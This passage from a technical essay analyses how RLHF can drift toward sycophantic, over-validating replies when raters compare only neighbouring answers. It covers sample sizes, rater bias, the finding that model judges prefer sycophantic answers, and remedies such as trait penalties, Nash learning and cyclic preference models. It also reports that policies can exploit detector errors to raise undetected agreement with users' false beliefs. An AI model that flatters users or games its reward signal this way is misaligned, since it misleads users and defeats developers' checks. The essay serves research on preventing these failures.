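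The endpoint comparison can establish whether raters reject the top level, and it takes about a tenth as many comparisons as establishing one small step. The developer can pool the last three steps before the top, with 65 comparisons for each, if they only need to know whether higher levels still win there on average.

The standard test ignores ties, so if 39% of comparisons are ties, getting 195 decided comparisons takes about 320 in total. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same adjustment for benchmarks that compare models. It calculates that detecting a 55% win rate takes 617 informative comparisons and detecting 60% takes 153. These numbers are lower than those above because the paper uses a one-sided test.

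Comparisons by the same rater, or by raters who work under the same conditions, are not fully independent. A standard correction multiplies the sample by

$$1 + (n-1)\rho,$$

where $n$ is the number of judgements in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If each rater judges 20 pairs and $\rho$ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95 and the 195 comparisons become 380. For the endpoints, 20 different raters with 20 different stories are much better than one rater who makes 20 choices.

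The correction for correlated raters can be large when the groups are big. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who label preference data, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

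### Auditing the raters

A larger sample doesn't remove a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under sustained strain may come to favour replies that validate the user immediately and unconditionally. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet. Most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation, and it's unclear how often people who compare chatbot answers work in similar conditions.

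A small effect could matter because it accumulates along a chain of comparisons. Suppose raters under strain supply 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the warmer reply. The overall preference for warmth then rises by 3 points. For a pair that would otherwise split evenly, this adds 0.12 to the log-odds. Over ten such steps, the log-odds increase by 1.2, so a reward model would give level 10 a 77% chance of beating level 0, even though the raters are indifferent when they aren't under strain.

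Developers usually check a reward model on labels held back from training. If the same raters supplied both sets, both contain the same lean, and the model is scored as accurate for reproducing it. A second group of raters, recruited elsewhere and working shorter sessions, should therefore repeat the whole ladder test. Each group judges all three kinds of pair, so the developer can compare the two groups' drift gaps.

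Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also list signs of changes in raters' states that an audit could find in ordinary records. Timestamps show how long a rater has been working and how many breaks they took. The share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work is a rough measure of exposure. If many raters' preferences change on the same day, the cause could be a new guideline or a change at the company that employs them. The hypothesis loses support if preferences stay stable once the analyst accounts for the topic, the model version and the guidelines.

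The planned pilot study will test only whether the text measures are reliable, by looking for heavy validation in replies from three successive training stages of one open model. Linking heavy validation to raters' states would require the raters' records or a controlled experiment.

Attention checks can miss a rater whose judgement changes during a session. *CIFAR-10H*, a dataset of image labels, includes ten such checks among each annotator's 200 images. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one annotator who passed eight of the ten and was nearly perfect for most of the session, but declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose this annotator because the drift was visible, so the case is weak evidence of how common such drift is.

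Unlike images, preferences usually don't have correct labels. For a ladder test, the developer can instead show the same pairs to some raters at the start of the session and to others at the end. Because the replies are identical, a consistent difference in win rates would have to come from the session.

### Raters who grow used to a trait

How much people like a trait can also change over weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that sought or avoided a relationship to different degrees. Participants talked to it every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Participants had come to like the relationship-seeking versions slightly less and the relationship-avoiding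 ones more.

Raters who see a trait for the first time may therefore overstate how much regular users will like it. Developers should repeat the endpoint comparison with people who have spent several weeks with high-level replies, and compare their choices with those of newcomers. They should not use return visits to measure liking, because in the same experiment, sadness at ending the conversations rose over the month, and rose faster for the relationship-seeking versions, even as their appeal declined.

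Professional raters could change in a different way, since reading gushing replies all day may lead them to see level 6 as normal and level 3 as cold. Each participant in Kirk and colleagues' experiment used only one version, so the experiment doesn't show whether exposure raises or lowers a person's favourite level.

### Tracking a training run

Comparing each new model only with its predecessor recreates the chain. Suppose the policy starts at level 0 of the ladder and each round of training raises it by one level. Each model then beats the previous one 60% of the time, and the first three also beat the starting model, but the fourth loses to the starting model in 80% of comparisons. About 20 comparisons per round against a fixed early model would probably catch this reversal in the fourth round.

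A single baseline can mislead, though. Against level 0, level 3 wins 60% of the time and level 8 wins 20%, so level 3 looks better. Against level 5, level 3 wins 40% and level 8 wins 60%, so level 8 looks better. Xu and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the baseline when GPT-4-Turbo judged 20 language models. They ranked the models by win rate against one baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings.

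Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the results into scores. With an adjustment for length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is small because the single-baseline ranking already agreed closely with the human one. For a run that might contain a reversal, the tournament's table of win rates is more useful than its scores, because a reversal would appear there as newer models beating those from nearby rounds but losing to those from distant ones.

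A tournament among 15 versions has 105 pairs, so comparing each pair 20 times would take 2,100 judgements. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament with fewer comparisons, which increasingly matches a new model with opponents of similar strength. This is efficient for a leaderboard, but it can leave out the comparison between the newest model and the first, so a developer who uses it to track a training run should add that pair.

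If the budget allows only a few baselines, very strong and very weak models are poor choices for ranking the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 baselines on 750 prompts. One of them, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so comparing models with o3 on those prompts could not show which of them was better. An early model can likewise become too weak a baseline once later models make far fewer mistakes, so a second baseline from the middle of the run would help.

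Mistakes also complicate the comparison with the first model. Raters may prefer a later model because it makes fewer mistakes, even if it has also become too flattering. Comparing whole models can't separate the two changes, so it can supplement the ladder test but can't replace it.

### The share of cyclic variation

A researcher who has compared enough pairs can also use the Hodge decomposition to calculate what share of the variation in log-odds is cyclic. This share is a useful summary but an unreliable sign of intransitive preferences. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) points out that a cyclic part makes such preferences likely but does not prove them. They arise only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that scores can represent.

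Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 1.0, B beats C with 1.0, and A beats C with 1.4. No set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly, because the first two add up to 2.0, but A still clearly ranks first and C last. If A instead beat C with log-odds of 2.6, the cyclic part would be just as large, but the chain would understate A's advantage over C. The drift gap for A against C is 0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second, so it distinguishes them.

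Small samples also produce apparent cycles by chance. The Bayesian model of Okahara and colleagues gives the probability that the true preferences allow any consistent ranking, and an uncertainty range for the cyclic part. It leaves out ties, and they applied it to dominance contests between animals, so it would need some adaptation for a ladder of replies.

### The limits of model judges

Using language models as judges would make all these comparisons much cheaper, but it could give the wrong answer when the comparisons are about praise. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet chose the more sycophantic of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Judges with that bias might accept level 10 when human raters would reject it. Newer, stronger models may judge differently, but a developer would have to check.

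Adding more model judges helps less than it seems, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

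Counting every model's vote as a separate observation can make a weak result look conclusive. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a significant preference 79% of the time when counting votes, but only 52% when counting each pair once. A ladder test with model judges should therefore count each pair once. It should also include at least 20 endpoint comparisons by people, because these are cheap to collect and the models' answers to them are the hardest to trust.

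### The closest existing tests

Kirk and colleagues come closest to running a ladder test with people. Their participants liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best and the strongest version less. On a scale where the strongest version was at 1, appeal peaked at 0.5, and they estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28. Raters who compared only replies between 0.28 and 0.5 would probably prefer more of the trait, and a reward model trained on their choices might keep giving higher scores to stronger versions past the peak.

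Kirk and colleagues' experiment couldn't have detected a reversal, because each participant rated only one version. Average ratings always put the five versions in a consistent order, whatever people would choose if they saw two side by side. The drift gap can't be calculated either, because the replies weren't scored with a reward model and there is no prediction to compare with people's reactions.

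Bharadwaj and colleagues compared four reward models with human raters on five traits. For each trait, they collected human judgements on 100 pairs, with three people judging each pair, and scored the same pairs with the reward models. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting. For sycophancy, the reward models preferred the altered answers about as often as people did, but the models and people often disagreed about which ones.

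These conflicts are errors on a single step, but the ladder's error appears only when replies are further apart, so a test with one altered version per trait would have missed it. A sample of 100 pairs is also too small to detect a slight preference reliably. It has an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of about 64%, so it would miss many steps like the ladder's.

A combined test could use 470 comparisons: 195 for the lower steps, 195 for the steps near the top, 60 for pairs five levels apart and 20 for the endpoints. Allowing for ties and correlated raters might triple the total, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the comparisons in a typical preference dataset.

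## What holds the drift back

A developer whose ladder test finds a reversal can add the missing comparisons to the training data. Other remedies change the reward, the objective or the way training proceeds. Each suits only some kinds of drift, and most still require evidence about distant answers.

### Distant comparisons

On the ladder, endpoint comparisons need to make up only about 3% of the data to stop the reward from rising with praise. Level 10 replies are harder to get than votes on them, because the starting model almost never writes them. A language model can rewrite ordinary replies to exaggerate a trait, but the developer has to suspect the trait in advance. Training a trial policy hard against the current reward model and collecting its answers takes more compute, but those answers will exaggerate whatever the reward model scores highly.

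Raters then compare these answers with the reference policy's. Correcting overshoot also requires comparisons among the higher levels, since a reply past the peak can still beat level 0. Distant comparisons do little to correct tilt, because raters who lean slightly towards praise at every distance will also choose level 10 over level 0, and the new data will be consistent with the existing reward.

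Weighting comparisons by how strongly raters feel makes each distant comparison count for more. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had raters mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied each comparison's loss by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. The resulting reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, against 91.5 for a model that ignored strength. If raters call every choice between neighbouring levels slight and every choice between levels 0 and 10 strong, each endpoint comparison counts as three. Endpoint comparisons then need to make up only about 1% of the data to flatten the reward across the levels.

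A routine cleaning step can increase the drift. Wang and colleagues averaged three raters' choices for each pair and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, because the raters disagreed. If three raters on the ladder each express a slight preference, a pair is kept only when all three agree. That happens for 28% of neighbouring pairs, and the higher level wins 77% of those pairs instead of 60%. A reward model fitted to them would make each step three times too large in log-odds.

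### Ratings

Absolute ratings can rank two answers that nobody compared directly. If raters give the level 0 answer three points for helpfulness and the level 10 answer one point, the ratings imply that level 0 is more helpful.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise comparisons on the same prompts and answers. Raters scored both answers in a pair on a five-point scale and then said which they preferred. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.0 on RewardBench when trained on the helpfulness ratings, almost the same as the 92.7 it scored when trained on the comparisons. Training on the ratings first and then the comparisons gave 93.7. Extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time. That ranking is now out of date, and RewardBench has a successor. Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) found no consistent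 gain from changing the training objective, but did not test this combination of ratings and comparisons.

It's unclear how much these ratings would restrain drift. Raters gave them with both answers on the screen, and the difference in helpfulness correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference, so the ratings largely repeated the comparisons. Ratings could replace a missing comparison between the two ends of a chain only if raters scored extreme answers, preferably one at a time. Ratings are also coarse: when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference between them 45.5% of the time. This coarseness would hide small increases in praise as well as small improvements.

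The order of training also matters. If the model is trained on ratings first and then on comparisons of only neighbouring levels until the loss stops falling, its score will again rise with praise, regardless of the ratings. Training on both kinds of data at once would avoid this.

Ratings do provide a mark for "good enough", which comparisons lack. On the scale Wang and colleagues used, 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best comparison-trained model scored benchmark answers between −33.5 and 2.65, and those numbers have no such meaning. But the top of a rating scale is weak protection against overshoot if raters never scored the higher levels, because the network has to extrapolate to them.

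The policy that Wang and colleagues trained against this reward model wrote answers 27% longer than those of the model it started from. They argue that the extra text was useful because the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 38.1% to 57.6%. A language model judged those comparisons, so people might have disagreed.

### A penalty on the trait

Correcting a tilt in raters' preferences requires changing the reward itself, because more comparisons from the same raters will repeat the tilt. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They work out the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than in the reference policy.

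Training, as shown earlier, multiplies the odds of agreement by the average exponential weight of agreeing answers divided by that of correcting ones. Subtracting a constant from the reward of every agreeing answer shrinks all their weights by the same factor. The penalty that exactly cancels the growth is

$$\max\left\{0,\;\; \frac{1}{\text{pressure}}\,\log\frac{\text{average weight of agreeing answers}}{\text{average weight of correcting answers}}\right\}.$$

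If training would reduce agreement anyway, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the one trained with the penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would produce without it. It therefore keeps as much as possible of the other things the raters taught.

The right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example, where a few excellent frank replies outscore the flattering ones, the formula gives a penalty on flattery of 0.83 at a pressure of 1, 0.19 at a pressure of 2 and none at a pressure of 3.

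Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, because a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. The single penalty holds agreement steady only on average, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The remedy needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the policy's internal activations. All of these make errors that training can exploit. Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user, each scores 0.405 above the corrections, and the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten. At a pressure of 10, the formula keeps detected agreement at its starting level of 27%, but undetected agreement grows from 3% to 52%. The developer would measure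 no change, although the share of answers endorsing the user's mistake would have risen from 30% to 79%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of drift, but they describe the penalty as theoretical. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar agreement signal made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. Neither result shows whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of training's benefits than a cruder one.

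Penalties only work on traits that someone has thought to detect. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy. Suppressing one trait can also strengthen another, as when Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty and the model became more confident. For praise, the developer must also decide how much is excessive, which is hard without comparing responses that contain very different amounts of it.

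### A policy that no rival beats

A reversal can form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues introduced, therefore replaces scores with a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. These predictions don't have to be transitive, so they can represent a cycle.

Without scores, there is no highest-scoring answer to aim for, so Munos and colleagues define the goal as a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy writes an answer to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer their policy's answer. The solution is the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

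$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching when both use it. On average, it wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

If the preference model correctly predicts all of the ladder's win rates, the equilibrium policy is a mixture that produces level 3 about 58% of the time, levels 0 and 6 about 15% each, and levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 the rest of the time. It never goes above level 6. A policy that always produced level 3 would lose 60% of its comparisons to one that always produced level 6. Mixing in some level 0 replies removes that advantage, because level 0 wins 80% of its comparisons with level 6.

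Munos and colleagues think such mixtures better reflect people's differing tastes. In one of their examples, three groups of raters, one slightly smaller than the others, have preferences that combine into a cycle. Maximising a fitted reward produces the same answer every time, and a tiny change in group sizes can switch it to a different one. The equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time and changes gradually with the group sizes. On the ladder, however, mixing gives about one user in six a reply at level 6, even though most people prefer level 0 to level 6.

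Whether any of this prevents drift depends on what the preference model predicts for level 10 against level 0 when raters have compared only neighbours. Munos and colleagues say that a preference model, unlike a reward model, essentially does not depend on the distribution of its training pairs. This holds for pairs in the data, where it is an advantage. A reward model has to trade off fitting the endpoint comparisons against fitting the neighbour ones. A preference model can learn the endpoint result separately, ideally from a few dozen comparisons, and still predict the small steps correctly.

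Without endpoint comparisons, the preference model has to extrapolate. If it has learned that the warmer reply wins 60% of the time, it may well predict the same for levels 0 and 10. Level 10 then beats every other level, and the equilibrium is to write level 10 every time. The same happens in a case of tilt, where raters actually prefer the warmer reply however far apart the two levels are.

The training procedure does not supply the missing rater votes comparing initial and final outputs. Even when the policy competes against a blend of itself and the initial policy, as in one version, the preference model determines the winner, so the policy can learn only what that model already predicts.

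### Vectors instead of scores

A preference model that reads answers in pairs is slow when there are many of them. Ranking 64 answers takes 64 evaluations with a reward model but 2,016 with a pairwise one, and the pairwise model's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems. It reads each answer once and represents it by a vector, a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, each vector is an arrow in a plane, and the log-odds of A beating B are

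$$\text{length of } A \times \text{length of } B \times \sin(\text{angle from } A \text{ to } B).$$

Answer A therefore beats any answer whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows a third of a turn apart form a cycle in which each beats the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough coordinates can reproduce any finite table of log-odds.

Many different tables of pairwise win rates are consistent with the same comparisons between neighbours. Suppose the ladder's levels are arrows of equal length, each 27 degrees clockwise from the one below, with the length chosen so that the higher neighbour wins 60% of the time. Level 10 is then three-quarters of a turn from level 0 and beats it 29% of the time. If the arrows are instead 9 degrees apart and lengthened to keep the neighbour win rate at 60%, level 10 beats level 0 93% of the time. The model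 can represent a rejected endpoint, but neighbour comparisons alone can't determine whether level 10 is one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out another limit. Suppose one answer beats every member of a cycle. Arrows in a plane cannot represent this, because the cycle's arrows go all the way round and no arrow beats more than half a turn. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number there is some cycle that leaves no room for the winning answer. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

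$$\text{log-odds of } A \text{ beating } B = r(A) - r(B) + \text{cyclic term}(A, B).$$

The cyclic term is bounded, so an answer with a high enough score can beat every answer in a cycle. The score and the cyclic term resemble the split of preferences into a rankable part and a cyclic part, except that the network learns the two together and they may overlap.

Both teams tested their models on cycles they had constructed. Huang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four answers rated on several qualities. They derived a cyclic preference among three of the answers and added a fourth that beat all three. The hybrid model learned this pattern faster and more accurately than a four-coordinate General Preference Model, and a two-coordinate one could not learn the cycle. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on their constructed cycles. These tests show that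 the models can learn a cycle when the data include every comparison in it. They give little evidence about how often people's preferences form cycles, or how the models handle a cycle with a missing comparison.

The differences are small on ordinary preference data. Huang and colleagues trained each kind of model on the same 80,000 pairs and measured average accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four answers.

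| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry score | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, score and 2 coordinates | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, score and 4 coordinates | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid beats the best alternative by 1.23 points on the smaller model and 0.85 on the larger. Changing the hybrid's design shifted the results by similar amounts. On the larger model, a four-coordinate version without the limit on vector length reached 71.25%, more than either full version. The gain may therefore come as much from tuning as from cycles.

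Policies trained with the hybrid model improved more clearly. With the Gemma-based preference models, the final policy won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for a policy trained with Bradley-Terry scores. Part of this gain came from a training schedule that uses only the score in the first round and gradually adds the cyclic term. GPT models judged the results, and nobody tested whether people would reject the trained policies' answers in favour of the originals. Huang and colleagues note that training with the General Preference Model tends to produce longer answers, so representing cycles does not by itself stop a trait such as length from growing.

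### Moving from answer to answer

Another approach treats training as a series of replacements. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, begin with an answer from the reference policy and replace it with another, chosen at random but weighted towards answers that people prefer to the current one. If the current answer is $x$, the chance of moving to $y$ is proportional to

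$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(U(x,y)\big),$$

where $U(x,y)$ is larger the more people prefer $y$ to $x$. Repeating the step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which the next answer depends only on the current one. The probabilities of the different answers settle down at a geometric rate, and the settled distribution is the new policy.

If a single score explains all preferences, then $U(x,y) = r(y) - r(x)$. The current answer's score affects every option equally and cancels out, so one step gives exactly the policy that ordinary RLHF aims for. Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences depart only slightly from a score, their method and a form of Nash learning give nearly the same policy. Their method's first step is close to RLHF with each answer's average preference as the reward, and the second step makes most of the correction for cycles.

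The ladder shows how much the missing comparisons matter. Let $U$ be the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $x$, and suppose the reference policy produces outputs at each level half as often as at the level below. With the ladder's true win rates, the average level rises only from 1.0 to about 1.1. If $U$ instead extends the trend from neighbouring levels, the chain settles at an average level of 2.5, the same average as RLHF at a pressure of 1.

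Koriyama and Liang also prove that a small error in $U$ causes only a small change in the final policy. The guarantee depends on the largest error over all pairs, including pairs that raters never compared. On the ladder, the error for the pair of levels 0 and 10 equals the drift gap of 5.44, no matter how accurately the model predicts the small steps.

The chain could also be used to choose a replacement when a user dislikes an answer. Suppose three people's rankings of three answers form a cycle. Someone needs three random draws from the equilibrium policy on average to see their favourite, but only two if each new answer is the one the group most prefers to the last. Here too, whether repeated replacements would take a user to level 10 depends on what the model predicts for distant pairs. Koriyama and Liang leave a practical implementation to future work.

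### The reference policy as a brake

The penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy slows every kind of drift, but it slows improvement just as much. In the earlier example of a trait that starts in 30% of answers, lowering the pressure from 10 to 1 cuts its final share from 96% to 39%, whether the trait is flattery or the correction of a common error.

A good starting model limits the drift on some prompts. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears where the reference policy is confident regardless of what the user believes, because it almost never writes an answer that agrees with the user's mistaken belief. Strong optimization pressure can still overcome this. If 1% of answers agree and each scores 0.405 above the rest, their share rises only to 1.5% at a pressure of 1, but to 37% at 10.

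Keeping the reference policy fixed between rounds, or restarting from the original weights, stops drift from accumulating across rounds. Some successful recipes do the opposite. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues found it useful to start the second round from the best policy of the first and to use that policy as the new reference.

### The case for keeping the score

Developers have practical reasons to keep a single score. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring an answer takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a model that writes out a comparison may have to generate hundreds. On their data, models trained to choose between two answers also did worse than those that scored each separately. The models that chose between answers reached at most 90.0 on RewardBench, though Wang and colleagues caution that a different or larger dataset might change this. Memory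 is another constraint. Gao, Chang and colleagues (*REBEL*, 2024) point out that the usual reinforcement learning method for language models already keeps four large models in memory, including the policy and the reward model.

Defenders of the score can also question how much the alternatives have to fix. Gao and colleagues write that intransitive preferences are frequent in practice, but random errors can produce cycle rates like those of the stronger model judges. If most cycles are noise, a model that can represent them may just learn the noise. The results of Huang and colleagues weakly support this suspicion, since going from two coordinates to four lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. The analysis by Koriyama and Liang also supports the defenders. If preferences are close to a score, the alternatives end up close to RLHF, and their added complexity brings little benefit.

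None of this helps if raters prefer every small step but firmly reject the endpoint. Training the score then requires distant comparisons, just as training the alternatives does, and fitting those comparisons makes the score get the small steps wrong. For praise, this means a user sometimes gets a reply at level 2 when they would have slightly preferred level 3. A pairwise model could avoid that error, but a developer would have to decide whether avoiding it is worth the extra computation.
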